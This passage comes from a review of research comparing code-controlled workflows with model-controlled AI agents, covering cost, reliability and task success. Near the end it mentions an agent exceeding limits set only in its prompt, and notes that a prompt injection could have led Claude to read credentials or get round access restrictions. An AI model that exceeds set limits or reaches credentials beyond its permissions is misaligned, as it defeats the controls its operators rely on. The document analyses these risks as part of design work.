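Overall reliability, which combines the first three groups, improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled technical faults and changed formats well, but some lost accuracy when the researchers reworded a task without changing its meaning. Most of the leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench, but several models' accuracy dropped markedly on GAIA, perhaps because a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a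 different web search. The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones. Across all models, the most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so the variation in those models came from sources other than sampling, such as the changing batch sizes that Horace He described. Agents that run at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these results suggest. The reasoning models ran with their providers' default settings because they don't let users set the temperature.

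### Knowing when a system will fail

An inconsistent agent would be easier to use if it could signal which results need checking. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. They then examined the ratings for calibration (whether, for example, tasks rated 80 succeed about 80% of the time) and discrimination (whether successes get higher ratings than failures). An agent that succeeds on 70 of 100 refunds and rates its confidence at 70 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify the 30 failures.

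Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models, although ratings on τ-bench were still generally too high. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, accepting only the highest-rated results was no better than accepting results at random for most models. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better than random, and only modestly. A shop that sent only low-confidence refunds to its staff would therefore have missed many mistakes.

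A model call inside a fixed workflow can also return a wrong answer with high confidence, but fixed control flow makes failures easier to study in advance. The shop can test the step that identifies orders on a thousand old messages, measure its error rate and look for the kinds of message that cause errors. Testing an agent's complete runs covers only a small sample of the sequences of actions it might produce.

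In both arrangements, test results apply only to the system tested. According to Pan and colleagues, a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact configuration in use. If the shop changes a prompt, a model or a tool, it has to retest whatever the change affects. In a workflow, that may be one step and the steps that use its output, while in an agent, a new tool description can change the order of steps throughout the run.

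Rabanser and colleagues compared models only as controllers. They used one harness for each benchmark, and the model chose the steps in both. They suggest that agents may have been more consistent on τ-bench because its tasks are more structured. This would fit the idea that restricting a model's choices makes its behavior more consistent, but the benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty. To isolate the effect of control flow, researchers have to keep the model, tools and tasks the same and change only what determines the next step.

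## Task success and cost when only the controller changes

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to changing only the controller. Banks and governments still rely on COBOL, a decades-old programming language, but few programmers know it well, so many organisations want to translate their COBOL programs into a newer language. Lwin and Kumar built two versions of a translation system with the same models, prompts and tools. In one version, code applies, validates and tests the model's translation in a fixed order, and decides whether to try again. In the other, the model chooses which tools to use and in what order, how to repair a failed translation, and when to stop.

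### COBOL to Python

The programs came from a standard COBOL test suite and averaged about 1,200 lines. Each has tests with known results. Lwin and Kumar ran every program repeatedly with three models and measured accuracy, the share of tests that a translation passed. They also measured how often a translation ran without errors and passed all its tests. They used the 5th percentile of accuracy across each program's runs as the worst case.

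| Model | Who controls the steps | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Runs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 96.6% | 95.9% | 90.2% |
| | Model | 96.4% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 96.9% | 96.2% | 91.0% |
| | Model | 96.4% | 95.8% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Code | 96.1% | 95.1% | 87.2% |
| | Model | 95.8% | 94.1% | 90.6% |

Code control had higher average and worst-case accuracy with every model, but by at most 1 percentage point. The share of runs that passed every test was 1.6 to 3.4 points higher under model control. The figures in the table imply that failed runs still passed 65% to 70% of their tests under code control, but only 43% to 56% under model control, so model control could have fewer failed runs and still have lower average accuracy. For example, suppose ten programs have ten tests each. If two programs fail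 one test each, accuracy is 98% and eight programs are perfect. If one program fails three tests, accuracy is 97%, but nine programs are perfect.

Lwin and Kumar emphasise in their abstract that code control had comparable accuracy, a better worst case and up to 3.5 times lower token use. The abstract doesn't mention that programs passed every test more often under model control, although they discuss this in the results. This may be the more useful measure for a company that wants to replace its COBOL, since someone has to repair any program that fails a test. On the suite's 382 programs, model control would leave about 6 to 13 fewer to repair than code control.

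The difference in tokens is much larger than any difference in accuracy. On complex groups of programs, model control often needed 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, compared with 400,000 to 700,000 under code control. Lwin and Kumar put the cost in the most expensive group at over $140 under model control and about $40 under code control. The ratio between these costs is more useful than the dollar figures, which are hard to reconcile with the token counts. Even at $15 per million, the price of Claude Sonnet's output, 2.25 million tokens would cost only about $34.

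Some of the extra tokens probably went to the repairs that got more programs through all their tests. For the same money, a team could run the code-controlled version two or three times and keep the translation that passed the most tests. Lwin and Kumar did not try this. It might help less than expected, because the same programs probably failed each time. Each program's worst runs were nearly as accurate as its average run, and random failures would have made the worst runs much worse.

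The smallest differences in the table deserve little weight, because Lwin and Kumar don't state how many times they ran each program, and in one of their tables the test counts for the Python versions don't add up to the totals given. Still, success rates were higher under model control with all three models, and the gap in tokens is too large for such errors to explain.

### Limits in code or in the prompt

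*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that changed a smaller part of the control. The team translated a large particle-physics program from Fortran to C++, with one agent writing the translations and another reviewing them for up to five rounds. The model chose the steps within each round, but the team enforced limits on it in two ways. In one setup, a harness called CodeScribe checked each tool call before running it and capped the number of model calls. In the other, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, received similar limits only as instructions in its prompt.

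| Model and limits | Runs | Files finished per run | Cost per file | Tool calls per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, limits in code | 3 | 12 to 15 | $0.95 to $1.07 | 25 to 30 |
| Claude Opus 5, limits in prompt | 2 | 13 and 15 | $1.88 and $1.18 | 40 and 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, limits in code | 2 | 3 and 3 | $1.94 and $2.09 | 130 and 148 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, limits in prompt | 1 | 3 | $1.12 | 40 |

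With Opus 5, the coded limits saved money without reducing the number of files. When the limits were only in the prompt, the writing agent often exceeded them, in one case making 67 model calls when the limit was 30. No agent exceeded a limit set in code. The cheaper of the two prompt-limited runs benefited from notes Claude Code had kept from an earlier run, which led it to skip a troublesome folder.

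The cost result reversed with the weaker model, Sonnet 5. It kept requesting commands that failed, some because CodeScribe didn't allow them, and each failure used another model call. A coded limit can therefore raise costs if the model doesn't adapt to it. There were few runs, and the two harnesses also differ in other ways, such as how they cache prompts, so the limits may not explain the whole difference.

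### The whole procedure in one prompt

Customer service, unlike translation, usually has no tests that settle whether the result is right, and code control did clearly worse in an experiment there. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 follow set procedures in conversations with simulated customers. In one condition, an orchestrator built with LangGraph, a widely used toolkit, moved the conversation through a graph of steps. In the other, the prompt contained the entire graph as text and the model kept track of its own place in it. They ran 200 conversations per condition for each of three procedures.

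| | Travel booking | Zoom technical support | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the graph | 14 | 14 | 55 |
| Failures with orchestrator | 24% | 9% | 17% |
| Failures with whole procedure in prompt | 11.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Model calls per conversation with orchestrator | 10.8 | 9.4 | 17.3 |
| Model calls with whole procedure in prompt | 8.7 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Cost per conversation with orchestrator | $0.077 | $0.054 | $0.174 |
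| Cost with whole procedure in prompt | $0.103 | $0.076 | $0.223 |

Putting the whole procedure in the prompt cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much, even though it took fewer model calls, because every call had to process the full text. Dennis and colleagues priced all tokens at standard rates, so caching might reduce or eliminate this difference. The orchestrator would benefit less from caching because the instructions in its prompt changed from step to step.

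A conversation counted as a failure if the model judging it scored it 3 or less out of 5 for completing the procedure. The judge, like the model being tested, was Claude Sonnet, so its scores might have been biased towards the freer text that Claude writes without step-by-step instructions. Dennis and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rescore all 1,200 conversations on the same five criteria. Claude's scores were higher with the whole procedure than with the orchestrator in all 15 comparisons (five criteria for each of three procedures). GPT-4.1's scores were significantly higher with the whole procedure in 11 comparisons and with the orchestrator in none. The whole procedure's advantage in how natural the conversations sounded almost vanished, which suggests that Claude's scores were biased towards the freer text. Its advantages in completing the procedure, using the customer's information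 correctly and staying consistent remained for all three procedures.

The exact failure rates are less certain than the direction of the result. GPT-4.1, as a judge, gave the orchestrator an average of 4.69 out of 5 for completing the travel procedure. Since a failed conversation loses at least 2 points, at most about 16% of these conversations can have failed by GPT-4.1's scores, compared with 24% by Claude's. When the whole procedure was in the prompt, the same calculation gives at most about 6%, compared with 11.5% by Claude's scores.

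### Who chose the branches

The orchestrator left much of the control to the model, so this result is not clearly a defeat for code control. When the conversation reached a branch, the orchestrator made an extra model call to choose the next step. A travel conversation, for instance, could continue to "missing information", "needs clarification" or "information complete", depending on the model's answer. Code ensured only that the conversation followed one of the edges in the graph, as in any routing workflow.

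The two conditions also differed in what the prompt contained. The orchestrator inserted instructions for the current step only, so the model wrote each reply without the rest of the procedure. In one insurance conversation, a customer had already described hitting a deer with his car. The orchestrator moved him to a step about coverage, where the model asked again for details he had given, and the claim never reached a settlement. A model with the whole procedure in its prompt can relate those details to later steps and skip questions the customer has already answered.

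The experiment therefore tests the effect of dividing the instructions as much as the effect of code control. Separating the two effects would require a third condition in which the orchestrator still decides the step but the prompt contains the entire procedure. The agent also had no tools, so it could not pay a claim or look up a policy. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that orchestration may still help when an agent works with databases and other outside systems.

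In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with tools and got the opposite result. Their agents handled 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telephone services. One agent had the whole procedure and all the tools in its prompt, while the other received one step at a time, with only that step's tools. After each tool call, code chose the next step by checking the result against a written condition, such as whether the risk level was "acceptable".

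The scoring was strict. A conversation got zero if the agent left out a tool call, added one or made them in the wrong order, and otherwise its score was the share of correct inputs. With GPT-4o, the results depended almost entirely on whether something went wrong:

| Situation | Whole procedure in prompt | Code chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
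| The customer can't supply required information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

When a tool failed or a detail was missing, the agent given the whole procedure often continued anyway, while the agent under code control stopped as the procedure required. On average across the three domains, GPT-4o scored 0.717 with code control and 0.564 without it. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.649 with code control, higher than GPT-4o working from the full procedure.

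In both experiments, the code-controlled agent received its instructions one step at a time, so this alone can't explain why it lost in one and won in the other. One likely reason is how it chose branches. In Balaji and colleagues' experiment, code could check the tool results exactly, whereas in Dennis and colleagues' experiment, a model had to interpret what a customer had said. The measures of success also differ. A judge reading a conversation may forgive an extra question or a step out of order, but such deviations lower a score based on the exact sequence of tool calls.

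Another possible reason is that Balaji and colleagues used models from 2024. A more recent model might stop on its own when a tool fails. They also work for Observe.AI, which uses the winning design to handle more than 6,000 customer calls a day, so they had more experience with that design than with the alternative.

### Six weeks of tuning against a default prompt

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, by a different team, covers a broader range of tasks than the COBOL study. Kumar and colleagues wrote fixed workflows for 19 tasks, including financial questions, tax calculations, medical records and trip planning, then gave the same tools to a ReAct loop. Both used DeepSeek-V3.1. The workflows scored 0.64 on average and cost $0.70 per 100 cases, while the loop scored 0.56 and cost $1.66.

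The workflows scored higher on 12 tasks and the loop on 7. The largest gaps were in calculations with a set procedure, such as questions about financial reports (0.75 against 0.32) and income tax (0.50 against 0.15). The loop did better on several short reasoning puzzles and on customer service for a retailer, where its lead (0.56 against 0.52) was about two conversations out of 54.

In a third version, the model wrote a complete program for each case before seeing any tool results. This version scored 0.49, below the loop, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that models do worse when they have to decide every step in advance. By contrast, the people who wrote the workflows could test them on sample cases and correct them.

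The main comparison is uneven because the workflows contained knowledge about the task that the loop lacked. Over about six weeks, Kumar and colleagues improved the workflows on practice data, while the loop received a default prompt that didn't describe the procedure. They did this deliberately, to measure what that knowledge adds, but it means the 8-point gap doesn't measure the effect of control flow alone.

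Another of their tests suggests how much a written procedure can help. They wrote prompts for a single model call with no tools, which averaged 0.56, the same as the loop, but only 0.50 when the researchers excluded prompts that suggested a procedure to follow. That 6-point difference equals most of the gap between the workflow and the loop. A loop with the procedure in its prompt might have come much closer to the workflow's score, though on this evidence it would still have cost more.

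Prompt tuning can have even larger effects. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) used software to improve the prompts for several methods, with the same maximum budget for each. Tuning raised the accuracy of a single model call on programming problems from 20% to 82%, measured on the practice problems used to select the prompt. After equal tuning, coded patterns such as revision, debate and picking the best of several answers improved on a single call by at most 4.6 points on any benchmark, averaged over five models, and used roughly 2 to 4 times as many tokens as a plain single call. Leins and colleagues did not test agents that choose their own steps, but their results show that a measured difference between two designs can easily reflect how much work went into each prompt.

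### A leaderboard result

Qi and colleagues support their case against model control with a result on OSWorld, a benchmark that tests whether a system can complete tasks on a real computer, for instance in a web browser or across several applications. Their program runs the loop in code and calls Claude Sonnet 4.6 for judgments. It completed 86.8% of its tasks with a limit of 15 steps. On the public leaderboard, Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% and the best system, Holo3, scored 80.4%, both with a limit of 100 steps.

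These overall scores don't cover the same tasks. The program of Qi and colleagues handles only three of the benchmark's domains, and the leaderboard totals evidently include others. Holo3 is at most 4.1 points ahead of Sonnet 4.6 in any of the three, yet 8.3 points ahead overall, which would be impossible if the total were an average of those domains. The fairer comparison is within each domain:

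| Domain | Sonnet 4.6 on the leaderboard | Sonnet 4.6 in a coded loop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 78.5% | 93.5% | 15.0 points |
| Several applications | 60.2% | 80.0% | 19.8 points |
| Operating system | 91.7% | 100% | 8.3 points |

The differences remain large, and the model is the same. But Qi and colleagues took the other scores from the leaderboard rather than running those systems, so the harness, prompts and screen-reading method may differ as well as the control flow. They also built their program for these domains, while the leaderboard entry for Sonnet 4.6 is a general model. The step limits are comparable only if one step covers the same amount of work in both systems. A coded loop can do very well on such tasks, but we can't tell from this result how much of its lead comes from the loop. Measuring that would require testing a version with the same screen-reading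 tools and prompts in which the model chose the steps.

### Why the results disagree

Each of these experiments compares a version with more control in code to one with more control in the model, but the versions also differ in at least one other way.

| Experiment | How the code-controlled version chose its branches | What else differed | Better at the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lwin and Kumar | Code, from files, settings and test results | Tokens spent | Code on average accuracy, model on passing every test |
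| Dennis and colleagues | A separate model call | How much of the procedure the model received | Model |
| Balaji and colleagues | Code, from tool results | How much of the procedure and which tools the model received | Code |
| Kumar and colleagues | Hand-written code, sometimes using a model's answer | Tuning effort and knowledge of the procedure | Code on 12 of 19 tasks |
| Qi and colleagues | Code, sometimes using a model's answer | Probably most of the harness | Code |

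Much of the disagreement comes from these other differences. Code did well when it could read the relevant facts from a tool result or when people had written their knowledge of the task into the program. It did badly when its fixed steps depended on a model to interpret the conversation at each branch and that model wasn't shown the rest of the procedure.

The choice of measure explains some of the remaining differences. In the COBOL experiment, the better arrangement depends on whether one counts tests or finished programs, even though both measures come from the same runs. In customer service, a company might care about customer satisfaction, a correct sequence of checks, or both, but neither experiment measured all of this.

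The results on cost agree more closely. Code control used fewer tokens in the COBOL experiment and in customer service, and it cost less than half as much across the 19 tasks. Google's illustrative figures for its refund workflow are also lower with code control. The main exception is Sonnet 5 in the Fortran experiment, where it wasted calls on commands that failed.

### Which tasks suit which controller

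Code control has its clearest advantage when people know the steps and code can read the facts that determine each branch, as in tax calculations and most of a refund. The advantage shrinks as new cases keep requiring new branches. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a team that had this problem with a system that proposes improvements to recommendation software. The engineers first wrote a fixed sequence of reading, checking and repair, but new research papers and business requirements often needed another coded branch. They eventually let the agent choose what to read and how to revise its proposals, and kept permissions, budgets and output checks in code.

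The change created new problems because the agent could keep reading without settling on a proposal, or reopen a broad investigation after a minor comment from the reviewer. The team then split the work into two stages. The agent first had to submit a complete proposal, and then address only what was preventing its approval. This restored some of the order that the engineers had removed from the code, but at a coarser level.

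Automatic checks help both kinds of controller, but they can help model control more when the right repair depends on the particular error. This may be why more COBOL programs passed all their tests under model control. If the system can't check its work, a model that is free to continue may just use more tokens on a wrong answer.

Tasks that need conversation favour a model that has the whole procedure in its prompt. Customers give information out of order, change their minds and answer questions before anyone asks them. A graph can allow for this, but only with many more branches, and a model still has to interpret each message. The actions that follow a conversation don't require interpreting messages, because the system can read a delivery date or a failed credit check from a database. In the refund example, a model could hold the conversation with the full policy in its prompt, while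 code compares the dates and makes the payment.

Whether model control is worth the extra money also depends on what a rare failure costs. If model control adds $20 to the cost of translating a COBOL program but spares someone a manual repair in 1.6% of cases, it pays for itself when a repair costs more than $1,250. That is plausible for a 1,200-line program that few people understand. A higher success rate can therefore justify many extra tokens when someone will notice and fix the failures before the program goes into use.

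By the same arithmetic, code can be the better choice when a failure takes effect immediately. If an agent skips the policy check in one of 1,000 refund requests and wrongly pays a $35 refund, the shop loses an average of 3.5 cents per request. If a bank's agent skips the risk assessment in one of 1,000 loan applications and each such loan loses $20,000, the average loss is $20 per application, far more than the model calls are likely to cost. The bank would then have good reason to have code control that step, even if a model handled the rest of the conversation better.

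## Whether stronger models make surrounding code unnecessary

In the loan example, the bank keeps its risk assessment in code because an agent might skip it in one application out of 1,000. If a later model skips it in only one out of a million, the average loss falls from $20 per application to 2 cents, and the code seems much less worthwhile. A common argument extends this to most of the code around a model:

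1. Developers add structure around a model to make up for something it can't yet do reliably.
2. Models improve, so each of these weaknesses eventually disappears.
3. The structure then prevents no errors, but it still costs time and tokens and may stop the model from using a better method.
4. Developers should therefore build as little of it as possible and expect to delete what they build.

### The bitter lesson

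The argument follows a pattern that Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, found in 70 years of AI research. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first, but progress levelled off and a more general method using far more computation overtook them. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that building in our ideas of how we think does not work in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper and this favours the methods that can use more of it, namely search and learning.

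Sutton wrote about research methods, not business software, but some harness code fits his pattern well. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window. Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness to prevent this. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the problem did not occur, and the resets served no purpose.

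Only some surrounding code compensates for weaknesses in the model, as a context reset does. Other code enforces rules, such as a limit on refunds, that a shop would want to keep with any model. A third kind gives the model access to files, databases and a way to run programs. Better models are a reason to remove only the first kind, and recent experiments differ on how much of it is still necessary with strong models.

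### Machine learning without a search program

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested how much surrounding code, or harness, a strong agent needs for machine-learning engineering, in which it builds a program that makes predictions from data. Their main tasks came from MLE-bench, a benchmark based on public competitions on the website Kaggle. Its medal rate is the share of competitions in which the agent's entry would have won a medal against the human entries. Most systems for this work use an outer program that asks a model for solutions, runs them and decides which to develop further. The researchers kept the model, hardware and time budget the same and changed the harness in stages, mostly using the open model GLM 5.2.

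One study first compared a model that could only write a script, which code then ran, with one that could read files, run commands and fix its own errors. This access produced the largest gain in the study. The study then used code to choose which earlier solution the model should improve. Depending on the strategy, the code picked the latest solution, picked the best so far, balanced promising solutions against neglected ones, or had the model start afresh each time. After 24 hours, none of these strategies was significantly better than the others.

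Next, they removed the search program and let one agent work for the whole 24 hours. The harness gave it tools for submitting entries, checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background, and told it to continue whenever it stopped. This agent won significantly more medals than any of the coded search strategies. On 14 of the harder tasks, the researchers also tried adding more agents:

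| Version | Medal rate of the entry the system chose | Medal rate of its best entry |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| One agent that can delegate to sub-agents | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three agents on the same machine | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three agents that can also message each other | 33.3% | 53.0% |

None of the additions improved the result. Most differences were within the margin of error, but the version with messages did clearly worse than the single agent. Much of its loss came from choosing the wrong entry, since its best entries would have won medals in 53.0% of cases.

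Brilliantov and colleagues also compared the single agent with four published harnesses. With GLM 5.2, the single agent won medals in 62.5% of 30 competitions, against 47.1% for the best of the four harnesses. Its model usage cost $12.12 per run, against $1.95 for one of the harnesses, because it kept resending a long context. Renting the hardware for 24 hours costs a further $24 to $85, so the difference was a smaller share of the total cost than it might be elsewhere. With a weaker model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the harnesses had a higher average than the single agent, although the margins of error overlap.

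Records of the runs suggest why the search code added so little. The agent typically built one complete solution, then spent the rest of the time varying its parts and reusing the code that loaded and checked the data. Towards the end, it focused more on combining predictive models. The agent was still searching, which Sutton named as one of the methods that benefit from more computation, but the model, rather than the search code, chose what to try next.

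These results support the argument as it applies to code that directs a search or coordinates agents. They don't show that a strong model needs little surrounding code overall, since the largest gain came from code that let the model use a computer. The agent never saw its official scores, but it could estimate whether a change had helped by testing each attempt on data it already had. The tasks also didn't involve payments or approvals. The researchers acknowledge that some models may have seen the public competitions in training, and that they may have tuned their own agent more carefully than the others.

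### Procedures that still helped a strong model

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, found a lasting benefit from supplied procedures. The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with a human reference. All four versions of the agent used OpenAI's Codex, and the model always chose the moves:

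- The general version told the model to continue until it had finished.
- The reporting version instead told it to stop and report any difficulty. A script, not a person, received the report. It reminded the model of the goal and told it to continue.
- The reset version added code that restarted a level after the game was lost.
- The specialised version also handled resets in code. It sorted the records by level and attempt, and required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked.

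Each version ran with two models at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model and effort | General | Reporting | Reset | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

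The specialised version's lead over the reporting version shrank from 18 points with the weakest configuration to 7 with the strongest. This is consistent with the argument, but the reporting version scored 91 with the strongest configuration, so the lead could not have exceeded 9 points. Measured as a share of the points the reporting version was short of 100, the lead grew from 28% with the weakest configuration to 76% with the strongest.

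The reset code is the clearest example of how moving a procedure into code can help a model without giving it new information. The agent already had instructions to restart a level after losing, and the means to do so. Moving this step into a script still closed between 34% and 60% of the gap between the reporting and specialised versions.

Rodionov cautions that the better versions also used more computation. The specialised version cost about 4.5 times as much as the reporting version with GPT-5.5 at high effort, but only about 1.5 times as much with the strongest configuration. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the procedures and how much from the extra reasoning. Outside these games, the instruction to report difficulties raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, but made little consistent difference on practical command-line tasks.

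The two studies disagree partly because they tested different kinds of code. The search programs in the machine-learning study made choices that the model could make at least as well. In the games study, the model made such choices itself, and the code organised its records and performed a routine step. Familiarity with the task may also matter, since machine-learning competitions have well-known techniques that a model could have learned in training, while the games require it to work out new rules.

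### Harnesses that models build

A strong model can also write the surrounding code, or harness, for a weaker one. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, gave builder models 195 sample questions about what people in a story believe or want. Each builder could test and revise a harness for a weaker target model, which then answered a set of 3,900 questions. The best harness raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini from 0.49 to 0.91 without changing the model.

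Most of the improvement came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, sending different kinds of question to different procedures, and enforcing the answer format. Asking the target model to reason longer or try more answers helped less. For example, suppose Anna leaves a room and Ben moves her keys. If code can establish that Anna didn't see this, it can infer that she will look where she left them. On one of the four benchmarks, the best harnesses turned the questions into rules of this kind, so the score of 0.91 measures the code as well as the model. Most of the remaining errors were on harder questions, such as what one person thinks another believes.

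The harnesses helped the stronger model, Gemini-3.5-flash, less than they helped GPT-5.4-mini. This fits the argument that surrounding code loses value as models improve, although the stronger model also had less room for improvement. Even as models improve, a company may prefer a small, cheap one for thousands of routine messages, and Qian and colleagues show that good surrounding code can make such a model much more useful.

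Models can also improve a harness by studying its failures. In *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model examined records of an agent's work and revised the agent's prompts, procedures, tools and memory. The resulting agents outperformed human-designed ones across 13 test settings. In one example, a programming agent often saved its changes in a way that made its final submission empty. Adding a check before submission raised the agent's success rate by more than 2%.

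The check compensates for a weakness that a better model might not have, but an engineer wouldn't have to find the problem and write the solution by hand. This is close to Sutton's advice, since he objected to people building their own discoveries into AI systems and wanted systems that could make discoveries themselves. Stronger models may therefore reduce the amount of code that people write around them without reducing the total. The models' code may not be good enough, though. In *AgentOrch*, even the strongest models did worse when they had to write the whole workflow in advance.

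### Procedures inside a model's weights

Another way to eliminate the orchestrator is to train a model to follow a procedure without receiving it in a prompt. The same research group that compared an orchestrator with a full written procedure in customer service tried this in a further experiment. Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, used the same three procedures, for travel booking, Zoom support and insurance claims. Their method had four steps:

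1. People described the procedure as a flowchart.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote thousands of example conversations that followed paths through it.
3. The researchers trained a small open model on these conversations, adjusting all its weights, the numbers that determine its output.
4. The trained model talked to simulated customers with only a short prompt, such as an instruction to be a helpful travel assistant.

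The travel model had 3 billion weights and the other two had 8 billion each. On insurance claims, Sonnet with the whole procedure in its prompt cost 462 times as much per conversation as the small model. If Sonnet cost $0.223, as in the earlier experiment, the small model would cost about a twentieth of a cent. The smallest ratio across the three procedures was 128. These figures exclude the cost of producing the training conversations, training the model and testing it.

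The 8-billion-weight models achieved 87% to 98% of Sonnet's quality scores with the full procedure in its prompt. The failure rates vary more:

| | Travel booking | Zoom support | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on the procedure | 5.5% | 11% | 9% |
| Sonnet with an orchestrator | 24% | 9% | 17% |
| Sonnet with the whole procedure in its prompt | 11.5% | 0.5% | 5% |

On Zoom support, the small model averaged 4.5 out of 5 but failed 22 times as often as Sonnet with the full procedure. Its weakest score was for using information correctly, and Dennis and colleagues think it lacked general knowledge rather than the ability to follow the procedure. On travel, the trained model scored significantly higher than the same small model under an orchestrator on four of the five quality measures, but the two failed about equally often, in 5.5% and 4.5% of conversations.

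This method removes the procedure from the running software, but people still have to write it. It also makes the procedure harder to inspect. A developer can read the refund program, or a prompt with the same error, and see that it wrongly counts 30 days from purchase. In a trained model, the rule is spread across billions of numbers, so the developer can't read which date the model will use. The flowchart and the training conversations only show what the model was meant to learn. The insurance flowchart has 2,381 paths even without loops, and the training set had 2,700 conversations, so the model saw little more than one example per path on average.

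Changes also take longer. Retraining takes 30 to 50 minutes, which is manageable for a policy that changes once a month. But retraining to correct one rule changes weights that affect the whole conversation, so a careful company would retest the entire procedure.

### How much work agents complete alone

The argument also depends on how quickly models improve at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Despite these large gains, the agents still failed more often than they succeeded.

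Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved starting the training, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some work that seemed finished contained mistakes that people had to correct. A team could therefore safely remove a check from one kind of task long before it could remove the same check from another.

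The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

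Better models probably account for much of this rise, but surrounding code also contributed. Fable 5's harness included a second agent that examined the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for other models. According to the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, this review loop let Fable 5 use the extra money to improve its work.

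Benchmark scores may also overstate how well an agent will do in a particular workplace. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts predict. Companies would do better to test a new model on their own work, with and without each piece of compensating code, than to remove the code because the model scores higher on public benchmarks.

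### Rules that remain

Some rules would still be needed even if a model never made a mistake. If the shop requires a manager to approve every refund above $500, a model's decision does not meet that requirement, even if the model judges refunds better than any manager. The same applies when a law gives someone a right to a human decision or requires a company to wait a certain time before it acts. These requirements remain in force until the people responsible for them change them.

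Other rules concern only the result, such as a rule that no refund may exceed the price paid. A reliable model could follow this rule without code to enforce it. But the shop would gain very little by deleting the check, since it is one line, takes almost no time to run and catches the rare refund that the model sets too high.

Some limits become more important as models improve. In an early version of Anthropic's service for running agents, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials for other systems, so a prompt injection could have led Claude to read those credentials. One remedy was to restrict what each credential allowed, but Anthropic points out that this relies on an assumption about what the model can't do with limited access. A more capable model might find a way around the restriction. The engineers therefore moved the credentials out of reach of the model's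 code.

A developer can prepare for better models by keeping these kinds of code apart. If the $500 rule is a step in a workflow that also splits up the model's work and corrects its usual errors, someone who replaces the workflow with an agent may delete the rule by accident. If the rule is inside the payment tool, the shop can remove the workflow and the tool will still block a $600 payment that lacks a manager's approval.

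## Finding and fixing faults

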